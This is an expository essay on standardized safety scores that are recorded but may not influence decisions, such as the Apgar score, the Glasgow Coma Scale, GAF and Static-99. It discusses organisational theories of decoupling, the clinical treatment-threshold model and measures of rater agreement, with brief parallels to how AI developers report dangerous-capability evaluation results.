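# Standardized safety scores that are reported but not used in decisions, in medicine and in AI

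## What standardized scores are for, and what it means to ignore one

A standardized score is a number or category produced from fixed items and fixed scoring rules, so that different raters of the same case should reach the same result. Medicine uses many of them. Staff in hospitals, clinics and forensic review boards (the panels that decide whether a patient detained after an offense may leave) score pain, consciousness, and the risk of falls, suicide or violence, and record the results. Those results may or may not change what anyone does. Companies that build the most capable AI models now also publish scores, from tests of whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, and it is similarly unclear whether a company would have released its model regardless of the score.

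One example is the Apgar score, which the American anesthesiologist Virginia Apgar proposed in 1952. One minute and five minutes after a birth, someone in the delivery room gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color, for a total of 0 to 10. American pediatricians and obstetricians consider a five-minute score of 7 to 10 reassuring, 4 to 6 moderately abnormal and 0 to 3 low.

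An experienced midwife may also glance at the same baby and conclude at once that it needs help. This overall judgment, formed without a fixed scoring rule, is called gestalt. It can draw on things that no form records, and two midwives may disagree without being able to show where their judgments diverged. A mechanical rule, also called an actuarial rule, always turns the same inputs into the same prediction or decision. Newborn care, for example, has a rule for chest compressions. Under the 2025 guideline from Resuscitation Council UK, staff start them if the heart rate is still below 60 a minute after at least 30 seconds of effective ventilation. A score alone is not a rule of this kind, because somebody still has to decide what to do at each score.

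Structured professional judgment is a compromise, common in forensic assessments of violence risk. The assessor must rate every item on a fixed list, such as past violence or substance use, but then judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high without using a formula to combine the ratings. Two assessors who give a patient identical ratings can therefore reach different verdicts.

Clinical tools similarly differ in how much they guide the user's decision. *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* distinguishes assistive tools, which only calculate a probability, from directive tools, which also recommend an action.

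The same terms apply to tests of AI models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon. Some are question sets that developers can run quickly. Others are closer to clinical trials. Novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward an attack, some with the model and some without, and the result is the difference in their success. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or further review. A safety framework is the published policy that sets out a developer's thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. The public learns the results from a model card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its intended use, limits and test results. Leading developers publish a longer version, called a system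 card, that includes safety evaluations and the reasoning for release.

The question sets produce standardized scores, but the verdict on the model is usually not standardized. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on practice among its member AI developers, describes analyzing test results using expert judgment and broader context. The outcome will then "inform follow-on decisions". A forensic psychologist would call this structured professional judgment, in which the tests are standardized but no fixed rule determines the conclusion.

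A score also depends on which version of the model was tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model without safeguards, which refuses no request, from the version customers use, which has training and filters to make it refuse dangerous requests. A low score from the customers' version may mean only that the model declined to answer.

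### Four jobs

A score can decide an action, when a particular value triggers it without further discussion, or it can inform a judgment as one consideration among several. People who complain that everyone ignores a score usually have only the first use in mind. A clinician who sees a high score, weighs it against the rest of the case and decides against the action it supports has overridden the score without ignoring it, since an even higher score might have changed the decision.

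Scores also help staff communicate. A nurse on the telephone can give a number instead of a long description, provided the person at the other end scores the same way. A score can also leave a record for outsiders such as auditors, courts, researchers, regulators and the public. A dangerous-capability score might serve all four purposes. It might delay a release, inform the executives who decide, convey the testing team's findings to management, and appear in a system card for outsiders to read.

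A score can serve one of these purposes well and another not at all without anyone having failed. This becomes a problem when outsiders see the score in the record and wrongly assume the decision was based on it.

### The Apgar score

Almost every baby born in the United States, Europe and most other countries gets an Apgar score, according to Rozycki, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing newborn scoring with each resuscitation (ANSWER)*. But staff make the most important decision in the first minute of life, whether to help the baby breathe, without waiting for the first score, which is due 60 seconds after birth. *Part 5* (2025), the newborn chapter of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines, recommends assisted ventilation for a baby who does not breathe within 60 seconds of birth, or whose heart rate stays below 100 beats a minute despite drying, warming and stimulation.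 British staff assess breathing, heart rate and muscle tone as soon as possible after birth, then recheck breathing and heart rate every 30 seconds.

In their joint statement *The Apgar Score* (2015), the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the score as a convenient way to report a newborn's condition and response to resuscitation, but warned against using it to predict an individual child's outcome. They also wrote that "resuscitation must be initiated before the 1-minute score is assigned" (quoted in Contemporary Pediatrics, *AAP recommends Apgar score expansion*). The score therefore does not determine whether a baby needs initial resuscitation, which steps to take or when to take them.

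Virginia Apgar also thought resuscitation should not wait for the score. In *The Newborn (Apgar) Scoring System* (1966), she reported that staff in some clinics did no active resuscitation until they had assigned the one-minute score. "This is, of course, wrong," she wrote, because the pH of a baby's blood can drop from 7.4 to 6.9 in under five minutes. The score strongly influenced care in those clinics, but in a dangerous way.

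Delivery teams do act on several of the signs that make up the Apgar score. Heart rate, breathing and tone are also in the resuscitation guidelines. The British guideline now gives color less weight because staff judge it subjectively, especially across different skin tones. A team can respond to a baby's heart rate within seconds, record it in the Apgar score a little later, and never use the total.

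Other people do use the Apgar score. The two American bodies value it as a way to communicate a newborn's overall status. Researchers use recorded scores heavily. In a review of 500 papers from 2018 and 2019, cited by Rozycki and colleagues, 35% of the papers used the score to assess problems and interventions in pregnancy, and another 30% used it to study the mode of delivery or the mother's anesthesia. These uses are close to what Apgar wanted. By her own account, she set out to predict survival, compare methods of resuscitation and compare hospitals. She also hoped that having to score the baby would make staff watch it more closely in its first minute, a benefit that would not depend on the score itself.

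The score does trigger a few actions. The 2015 statement calls for a blood sample from the umbilical artery and an examination of the placenta when the five-minute score is 5 or less. It also says a score of 0 beyond ten minutes may help a team decide whether to continue resuscitation. The 2025 American guideline instead bases that discussion on the absence of a detectable heart rate by 20 minutes. Staff should therefore ignore the Apgar score when deciding how to help a baby take its first breaths, but use it when deciding whether to take the blood sample.

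Different observers can give the same baby different Apgar scores, which weakens the score as a record. In *Interobserver variability of the 5-minute Apgar score*, O'Donnell, Kamlin and colleagues (2006) showed ten-second video clips of 30 newborns to 42 doctors and nurses. The researchers supplied the heart rate from a monitor, so observers had only four signs to rate. Their scores still varied widely, on all four signs and for both well and sick babies. Staff at the deliveries had given scores 2.4 points higher on average. That gap doesn't settle who was right, because the staff had more information than someone watching a short clip. But a difference in information is unlikely to explain the disagreement among observers who watched identical footage.

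Apgar had seen signs of the same problem. Among 27,176 births in a large American study, the share of babies given a perfect 10 at one minute ranged from 0.6% to 31.1% across 13 hospitals. In Finnish data, where the midwife who delivered the baby assigned the score, the share was 83%. Real differences in obstetric practice might explain part of this variation. Apgar still advised that the person delivering the baby should never score it, because that person has too much invested in the result.

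Scoring from memory adds to the error. *Adherence to the neonatal resuscitation algorithm for preterm infants*, a study from a Spanish hospital, found that staff at the delivery commonly gave higher scores than reviewers of the video. The researchers pointed to the difficulty of recalling, after a resuscitation, how the baby had looked at five and ten minutes. Staff could not have used a score to guide the resuscitation if they only worked it out afterward.

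### Why agreement does not prove influence

Decision influence is how much a decision would have changed if the score had been different or absent. For a yes-or-no decision, the influence of having the score is the share of patients for whom the clinician's decision differs from the one the same clinician would have made without it. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same patient, so researchers often instead count how many decisions matched the recommendation based on the score.

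The two measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical ward of 100 patients shows. The hospital recommends close observation for any patient whose risk score is at or above a cut-off.

| | Close observation ordered | Not ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above cut-off | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Score below cut-off | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Decisions match the score in 32 + 53 = 85 of the 100 cases, so an auditor would report 85% adherence and 15 overrides. But the score influenced none of these decisions. On this ward, the doctor decides during the morning round, from an overall impression of the patient, and a nurse fills in the score that afternoon, so the doctor had no score to follow or override.

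Chance accounts for a good part of the 85 matches. If the doctor had ordered observation for 39 patients at random, the expected number of matches would be 100 × (0.40 × 0.39 + 0.60 × 0.61), or about 52. Most of the remainder arises because the doctor's order and the form's score both depend on how ill the patient is. The nurse also knows what the doctor ordered and, when more than one rating of an item is reasonable, chooses the one that fits the order. If a rater who did not know the orders would have produced 75 matches, the nurse's adjustments account for the other ten, raising agreement without changing anyone's care.

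In a second ward with an identical table, the nurse completes the score before the round. Without seeing the score, the doctors there would have matched its recommendation in 70 cases. Seeing it changed their minds about 15 patients, each time toward the recommendation, so its influence is 15 in 100. Nobody could detect this difference between the wards from the table alone.

Disagreement between a score and a decision is also an unreliable sign that the score was ignored. A doctor who meant to send a patient home may see a high score, observe the patient for six hours and then discharge them as planned. The record shows an override, although the score changed the patient's care.

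In *Assessing the postnatal condition*, Mense, Nögel and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,093 newborns, most of them very preterm, using a version of the Apgar score with tighter definitions. Babies with lower scores at one minute received more interventions at five and ten minutes. A score of 4 or less identified 51% of the babies who later needed intubation, chest compressions or epinephrine, while 86% of the babies who did not need them scored higher. Even leaving the guidelines aside, this correlation does not show that the teams were following the score. The simpler explanation is that babies in poor condition both score low and need help. Mense and colleagues suggest that a low one-minute score could identify babies who need more experienced staff. A hospital that adopted this as a rule would make the score influence care, which the correlation does not show it already does.

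### Which studies can detect it

To test whether a score influences clinicians' decisions, researchers need it to vary for reasons other than differences between patients. They can give the score to some clinicians and leave others to their usual practice. They can also remove a score already in use, as a few trials have done, or change it, for instance by showing clinicians the same written case with different scores. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* requires any study of a rule's impact to include a comparison, typically with a control group of clinicians who provide usual care. One such trial, described in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, randomized 79 physicians in a Dutch anesthesiology department who together treated more than 12,000 surgical patients.

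When a trial isn't possible, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off to test whether a score affects treatment. Patients one point above and one point below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their treatment suggests that the score caused it. This inference fails if staff move scores across the cut-off to fit a decision they have already made, as the nurse did in the first ward.

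Most studies of clinical scores don't test whether the scores influence decisions. According to *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, the vast majority of studies of diagnostic rules have measured accuracy, with no comparison against existing care. A score can be highly accurate and still have no influence on decisions. Better outcomes in a trial don't necessarily show that a rule influenced decisions either, because a rule can also work by changing when staff act, or through some direct effect of its own, much as Apgar hoped that scoring would make people look at the baby. To show influence on decisions, a trial has to record the decisions as well as the outcomes.

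Chart audits, correlations and counts of overrides show only association. Interviews add the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they had. A timestamp showing that a score was entered after the decision is strong evidence that the score didn't influence it, unless someone had already worked out the score in their head. An earlier entry shows only that influence was possible.

The experimental designs are mostly impractical for AI models. No developer releases a hundred comparable models, randomly assigned to have test results or not, and each release is a single decision by people who know a good deal about the model before the final scores arrive. Scores and safeguards may also share a common cause, the model's capability. A more capable model tends to score higher on dangerous-capability evaluations, and its developer may add safeguards that the staff would have wanted whatever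 the tests had found.

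## Theories of why organizations record numbers they do not use

On the first hypothetical ward, a nurse spent part of each afternoon scoring patients whose care the doctor had settled that morning. The hospital paid for the nurse's time, but the scores did not improve any decisions. Sociologists and organization theorists, writing about clinics, schools, companies and government agencies, have offered several explanations for why organizations record numbers they do not use. Decision theory offers another, which shows how a score can leave decisions unchanged even when everyone is competent and sincere.

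### Recording for an audience

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March were puzzled that people in organizations often gather information after deciding, request more before using what they have, and collect information that has no bearing on the choice. People who wanted information in order to decide would do none of these things. Feldman and March wrote of members of organizations, "They act first and receive requested information later," a passage quoted in Eight to Late's blog post about the paper, *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012).

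Their main explanation is that information symbolizes competence. Colleagues and superiors often can't tell whether a decision was right, but they can see whether the person who made it had data. A manager can therefore look more competent by requesting a report, even without ever opening it.

Feldman and March also gave more mundane reasons, which Eight to Late summarizes. The people who gather data are often not the people who use it. Decision-makers expect criticism in hindsight, so they collect information to cover every outcome. Colleagues slant figures to win arguments, so everyone learns to discount them. Organizations also collect some data only to watch for trouble. A hospital that scores a stable patient every shift and never acts on the result may be using the score as intended, to catch the one patient whose score changes. Unused scores are therefore weak evidence of signaling.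 A better test is whether staff collect more scores when a superior or a court might look at them. Signaling is the wrong explanation if staff ask for the score before deciding and ask just as often when nobody will know.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, attributed the motive to the organization rather than the individual. They argued that organizations adopt procedures that society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy, money and protection against charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Their closest example to a risk score is the econometric forecast. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the forecast, but it reassures investors, and managers can cite it to show that they acted prudently if their plans fail.

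Meyer and Rowan gave two reasons why an organization might not use a procedure it has adopted. General rules fit individual cases badly, as when a conventional treatment makes little sense for a particular patient, and rules from different outside bodies can conflict. Enforcing all the rules would make the organization's work worse, but openly rejecting them would lose it support. The stable solution is decoupling, the separation of formal procedures from what members do. Managers keep the procedure in place, leave the daily work to professionals, and avoid checking whether the work follows the procedure.

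Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Decoupled organizations depend on people assuming that their colleagues act in good faith, and that assumption can lead them to make a real effort. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good. They expected it in organizations such as schools, whose results outsiders find hard to judge. It would count against their theory if hospitals adopted scores only where the scores improved care, or if hospitals could drop a respected but useless procedure without losing support.

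Some direct evidence of decoupling comes from corporate stock buybacks. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their executives under control, and many announced programs to buy back their own stock. Westphal and Zajac followed these programs over six years in *Explaining institutional decoupling* and found that some companies carried them out while others left them largely symbolic. An announced buyback resembles a published safety policy because outsiders see the promise well before they can tell whether the organization kept it.

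If an auditor finds that a hospital's safety scores don't match its decisions, the gap alone doesn't show whether anyone intended it. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

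Two other scholars explain why the audience wants numbers in particular. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to fixed numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed its cost-benefit analysis while powerful opponents were contesting its water projects. Victorian actuaries, by contrast, told a British parliamentary committee that no formula could replace their judgment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can't inspect all of an organization's work, so they check whether it has a system for checking itself, and a complete set of forms may satisfy them. Power feared that staff might keep the audit well away from their real work, or reshape the work around whatever is easiest to audit.

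Porter and Power therefore allow that outside pressure can lead organizations to base decisions on a number, which Meyer and Rowan's theory makes less likely. If distrust is the cause, professionals whose judgment the public trusts should have more freedom to override a score than those whose judgment it doubts. The distrust theory would lose support if scores spread just as fast where nobody outside was asking for them. AI transparency laws put developers under this kind of pressure, and could lead them either to use scores in decisions or only to report them.

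The explanations above assume that outsiders who demand a procedure want people to follow it. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* (Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions that assumption and discusses "symbolic pressures". A regulator that requires a score but never asks how it was used may want only the completed form.

### Following the rule without the benefit

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In the familiar kind, policy–practice decoupling, an organization has a rule that its members don't follow. In means–ends decoupling, members follow the rule, but doing so doesn't achieve the rule's purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling is now more common and matters more, because demands for transparency and accountability push organizations to do what their policies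 say.

A score can strongly influence decisions without doing any good. For example, two hospitals might both have a policy of scoring every patient's risk of falling and putting an alarm on the bed of anyone who scores high. In the first, nurses fill in the form but place the alarms wherever they think best, so the score has little influence on their decisions and doesn't protect patients. In the second, nurses follow the policy exactly, so the score determines where the alarms go, but it still doesn't protect patients because the alarms don't prevent falls.

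The wording of the policy also matters. If it requires staff only to record the score, a ward can comply fully without ever consulting the scores. Similarly, an AI developer whose safety framework commits it only to run a test could ignore the result without violating the framework.

Bromley and Powell expected organizations with means–ends decoupling to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals. These signs at most suggest decoupling, since a hospital that is improving also revises its forms. Outcomes are better evidence. If patients do better because staff follow the policy more closely, the means and the end are connected.

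### Good reasons for bad records

The theories so far mostly concern managers and outsiders. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked at the people filling in the forms, in a 1967 chapter on "good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records (translated into German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, 2000). He and his coworkers wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. Trained sociologists went through the files of 661 cases and could infer an answer when a file didn't state it.

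The files showed who conducted the intake interview in 99.7% of cases and the results of psychological tests in 98%. But they had no information about the patient's education in 61% of cases, occupation in 56%, or motivation for therapy in 32%. Only about one file in ten stated directly whether the conference that considered the applicant was planned or improvised.

Clinic records were poor partly because some information takes time to collect. A clinician can record a patient's sex at a glance, but a work history takes an interview. Garfinkel thought that hiring more clerks would not fix the records, because time was not the only obstacle. Staff had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could specify, and they knew that someone might use it to judge them. Many also considered paperwork less worthy than their clinical skills. When administrators insisted on better records,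 staff were likely to find informal ways to protect their other duties and keep management misinformed.

Garfinkel argues mainly that staff assemble a file in case they ever have to show that they treated the patient properly. A file can serve that purpose well and still be useless to a researcher. The percentages establish what was missing, but his explanation of why rests on argument and on his knowledge of the clinic. It can still be tested. If it is right, files from different clinics should have the same gaps, as he reported they did, and the gaps should persist despite attempts at reform. If hiring more clerks were enough to fill them, cost would be the better explanation.

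Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* found that nurses kept most of their clinical records outside the patient's medical record, even though they found them more useful in their work than the administrative records that mostly went into it. A researcher who reads only the official chart could therefore miss the notes that guided care, including any informal score a nurse jotted down.

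### When no result could change the decision

A clinician may also leave a score unused because no possible result would justify a different decision. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer explained this reasoning in a 1975 paper and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient has the disease and a net harm H if not. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second, which happens when p is above the treatment threshold:

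p* = H / (H + B)

If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 9, p* is 1/10, so the clinician should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%.

Suppose each patient in a group has a 30% risk of disease before scoring. Of every 100 patients, the score identifies 60 with a 20% risk and 40 with a 45% risk. The score is informative, since the second group has more than twice the risk of the first. But both groups are above the 10% treatment threshold, so the clinician should treat everyone, just as without the score. The expected gain from treatment is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 for each low scorer and 0.45 × 9 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.5 for each high scorer. The average gain is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.0, the same as treating everyone without scoring them, so the score has no decision value.

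The same score can matter for a different treatment. If the benefit is 3 instead of 9, p* rises to 0.25. Without the score, the clinician would still treat everyone, because 30% is above 25%. With the score, the clinician should not treat the 60 low scorers. The score's decision influence rises from 0 to 60 patients in 100, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for physicians, gives a real example of a test that would not usually change treatment. Patients with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, have about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76%, so neither result would change what they do. The probability at which physicians treat can be very low when the untreated disease is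 dangerous. If a patient might have a blood clot in the lung and can't safely have the definitive test, many physicians say they would give anticoagulants at a probability of 5% to 10%.

In their 1980 paper, Pauker and Kassirer added the risks and errors of the test itself to the model, which gives two further thresholds. The physician should test only between them, treat without testing above the upper one, and neither test nor treat below the lower one. Many hospitals nevertheless score every patient on admission, including those for whom the answer is already clear. If the model is right, many scores in these hospitals will probably go unused, even if every clinician reads every score.

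A score that is not used for one decision may still affect another. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from Burkina Faso, uses the broader term "decision threshold", which also covers choices such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. A researcher who checks only whether treatment changed could miss an effect on referrals.

The model needs some adjustment for scores that predict falls, suicide or violence, which are events to be prevented rather than diseases a patient already has. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) showed that the original formula counts such an event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Under the revised formula, when benefits and harms matter equally to the patient, treatment is justified if the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the treatment's harm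 divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Suppose a precaution prevents 20% of falls and does each patient 2% as much harm as a fall. The threshold is 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%. If it prevents only 4% of falls, the threshold is 50%, and even a patient with a 45% risk shouldn't get it. If it prevents none, it isn't justified at any score, however accurate the score is. Applying it to every high scorer anyway would be a clear case of means–ends decoupling.

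Whether clinicians reason this way is less certain. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, written cases about lung clots and leukemia. Fewer participants chose treatment as its benefits shrank relative to its harms, which the model predicts. But the researchers had told participants the model's recommended threshold and kept the probability of a lung clot at 50% throughout, so the lung-clot cases tested responses to a changed threshold, not to a changed score. A version of the model that added anticipated regret and intuition fitted the answers better than the original. The 2018 paper also acknowledged that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those seen in practice.

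### Telling the explanations apart

The threshold model explains why a sensible clinician might not act on a score, but not why the hospital records it for every patient. Explaining that may still require one of the organizational theories, and several of them could be true of the same hospital.

Trials that remove a score, as some have done with fall-risk scores, can't separate all of these explanations. If care stayed the same without the score, that would fit signaling, legitimacy and defensive record-keeping equally well. It would also fit the threshold model if few patients were near the threshold. Researchers could then look at just the patients near it. The threshold model predicts that removing the score would change these patients' care, while the three organizational theories give no reason to expect a change. Researchers could also test whether a more accurate score changes care,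 but the improvement would have to be large enough to move patients across the threshold. In the example with a 10% threshold, a low score would have to lower a patient's estimated risk from 30% to below 10% to change the decision.

| Explanation | If the hospital removes the score | If outside scrutiny grows | If the score becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling competence | Same decisions; staff find other data to display | Staff gather more data, some of it after deciding | Same decisions |
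| Winning legitimacy | Same care; outsiders lose confidence | Better paperwork; same care | Same care |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff act differently; outcomes stay the same | Staff follow the rule more closely; outcomes stay the same | Staff act on different patients; outcomes stay the same |
| Defensive record-keeping | Same care; less paperwork | Fuller records where staff fear blame | Same care |
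| Outside distrust | Outsiders demand a replacement | More scores and audits; less room for judgment | Little change unless outsiders can verify the improvement |
| Treatment threshold | Decisions change only for patients near p* | No change, unless fear of blame shifts p* | Decisions change once results cross p* |

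## How reliable clinical scores are, and whether they beat clinical judgment

A clinician may set a score aside simply because a colleague might have given the same patient a different number, or because the clinician might predict the outcome just as well without it. The first concern is about reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing by different raters or at different times. The second depends on the score's predictive validity, or how well it forecasts the outcome it was designed to predict.

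### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of a score's reliability is the percentage of patients who get the same score from two raters. It makes the raters look more reliable than they are when most patients belong in one category. For example, if two nurses each sort the same 100 patients into low and high risk of falling, and both rate most patients low risk, they will agree on many of them by chance.

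| | Second nurse: low risk | Second nurse: high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse: low risk | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First nurse: high risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The nurses agree on 90 patients. But each calls 90 patients low risk, so if both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the patients. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

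kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The figure is low because the nurses often disagree about which patients are at high risk. Of the ten patients each nurse called high risk, the other nurse agreed about only five.

If each nurse had instead called 50 patients low risk and the nurses had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappas from wards with different mixes of patients are therefore hard to compare.

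On a scale with many points, ordinary kappa counts a one-point disagreement between raters as heavily as a ten-point disagreement. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more, often by squaring them. Researchers also use the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. It rises when the patients are more varied, even if the raters are no more careful.

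In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the convention of calling a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they did not base these cut-offs on patient care.

### The Glasgow Coma Scale

The Glasgow Coma Scale, introduced in 1974, is the most widely used measure of consciousness after an injury. Staff rate eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, for a total of 3 to 15. The total can affect whether a patient gets a breathing tube, an intensive care bed or a full trauma team.

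In *Interrater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale scores in the emergency department* (Gill, Reiley and Green, 2004), two senior emergency physicians independently scored 116 patients with altered consciousness within five minutes of each other. They gave the same total to only 32% of the patients. *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported much better agreement at a Chinese trauma center, where 71 nurses had completed 19 hours of training and passed a test of agreement before the study began.

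| Share of patients given identical scores | Gill and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eye opening | 74% | 87% |
| Speech | 55% | 87% |
| Movement | 72% | 75% |
| Total | 32% | 65% |

Training probably explains some of the difference, but so does the choice of patients. Everyone in the American study had altered consciousness. Only 26% of the 875 Chinese patients had a brain injury, and the researchers excluded people with dementia, a breathing tube, or recent alcohol or sedative use. Alert patients are easy to score, and among the Chinese patients, the odds of identical scores for those with a brain injury were about a fifth of the odds for the others, after adjustment for other factors.

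Zhang and colleagues also reported a weighted kappa of 0.96 for the total, even though the nurses gave different totals to a third of their patients. Weighted kappa was high because most of the differences were small. Ninety percent of the paired totals were within one point of each other, and the average squared difference was 0.84. A weighted kappa of 0.96 implies an average squared difference of about 21 between randomly paired scores. The nurses clearly distinguished comatose patients from alert ones, but whether they were consistent enough for a decision depends on the cut-off. If a hospital calls the trauma team at 13 or below, two nurses who score the same patient 13 and 14 disagree about whether to call it, although a one-point difference barely lowers weighted kappa.

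Reith, Van den Brande and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale*, reviewed 52 studies with 13,142 patients and rated only seven as good. In those seven, 85% of the kappas were at least 0.6, compared with 56% in the poor studies. Reith and colleagues judged the scale adequately reliable and rejected calls to abandon it. They found the total less reliable than its three parts, as expected, because a disagreement on any part can change the total, so they advised staff to report the parts separately. In studies that rated the total as part of APACHE II, a severity score used in intensive care, kappa averaged only 0.34.

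Two raters can also agree on a wrong score. In *Glasgow Coma Scale scoring is often inaccurate*, emergency medical providers scored ten video cases that two neurologists had already scored in perfect agreement. The providers gave the correct total 33% of the time, and 9% of them gave scores that do not exist on the scale.

### Psychiatric ratings and diagnoses

The Global Assessment of Functioning (GAF) requires much more interpretation. A clinician considers a patient's symptoms, work and social life, and combines them into one score from 1 to 100, where higher means better functioning. If symptoms and functioning would get different scores, the clinician uses the lower one.

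Reliability varied widely within one Norwegian trial of treatments for personality disorder. *Health service costs and clinical gains of psychotherapy for personality disorders* reports that day-hospital staff rated the patients at the start, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.56 with those of an independent rater. Research fellows did the later ratings, and the correlation was 0.81 at eight months, 0.85 at 18 months and 0.94 at three years.

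The researchers' ratings may have been more reliable than the staff's for reasons other than skill, because the comparison changed in other ways too. *Contours of a causal feedback mechanism between adaptive personality and psychosocial function*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that a single expert checked the first ratings, while two experts who had reached a consensus checked the later ones, which is a more consistent standard. The patients may also have been more alike at the start, when all of them needed treatment, which would lower the correlation. The 95% confidence interval for the staff's figure ran from 0.02 to 0.83, so the staff may have been nearly as reliable as the researchers or hardly reliable at all.

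*Multilevel analysis of the determinants of the global assessment of functioning* also cites reports that the scale has low reliability in routine clinics. It notes that brief training helps, although nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

The American Psychiatric Association dropped the GAF from DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual, mainly because the scale was conceptually unclear, mixing symptoms, suicide risk and disability, and had questionable measurement properties in routine practice. A patient with severe delusions may hold down a job, and another with mild symptoms may be unable to leave the house, so one number can't describe both symptoms and disability. The association suggested a World Health Organization disability questionnaire for further study instead.

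People kept using the GAF anyway. In 2013, the US Social Security Administration told its adjudicators that they could still consider GAF ratings as opinion evidence in disability claims. Norwegian researchers later published *Revised manual for the Global Assessment of Functioning scale*, though they acknowledged continued skepticism about combining symptoms and functioning in one scale.

Psychiatric diagnoses, which clinicians assign using fixed criteria from the DSM, raise similar problems. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported kappas for 23 diagnoses. Five were between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. The kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder,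 0.46 for schizophrenia, and only 0.28 for major depressive disorder, which is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

Separate interviews are a hard test of reliability because patients change from one week to the next and tell different clinicians different things, whereas two raters watching the same recording can disagree only in their interpretation. But separate interviews resemble ordinary practice, where a patient who seeks a second opinion has to tell the story again. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2012), who helped to plan the trials, wrote before the results came out that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Regier and colleagues called the same range "questionable", and Landis and Koch would have called it "fair". The kappa for depression fell in this range, so whether it was high enough depends on which label a reader accepts.

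### Researchers and routine staff

Comparing clinicians' and researchers' ratings of the same files avoids some of the problems of the Norwegian trial. One study did this with the Static-99, an actuarial tool for predicting whether a man convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. The tool adds up ten items from his file, such as prior sexual offenses, and sorts the totals into four risk categories. Researchers rescored the files of 100 men whom clinicians had assessed at a Canadian outpatient program.

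The intraclass correlation was 0.92, which is conventionally rated excellent. Yet the totals were identical for only 57 of the men, and for 18 the difference was enough to change the risk category. The researchers usually gave the higher score, apparently because they found risk factors in the file that the clinician had missed. In six of the 75 cases with enough detail to check, the clinician had added up the items incorrectly.

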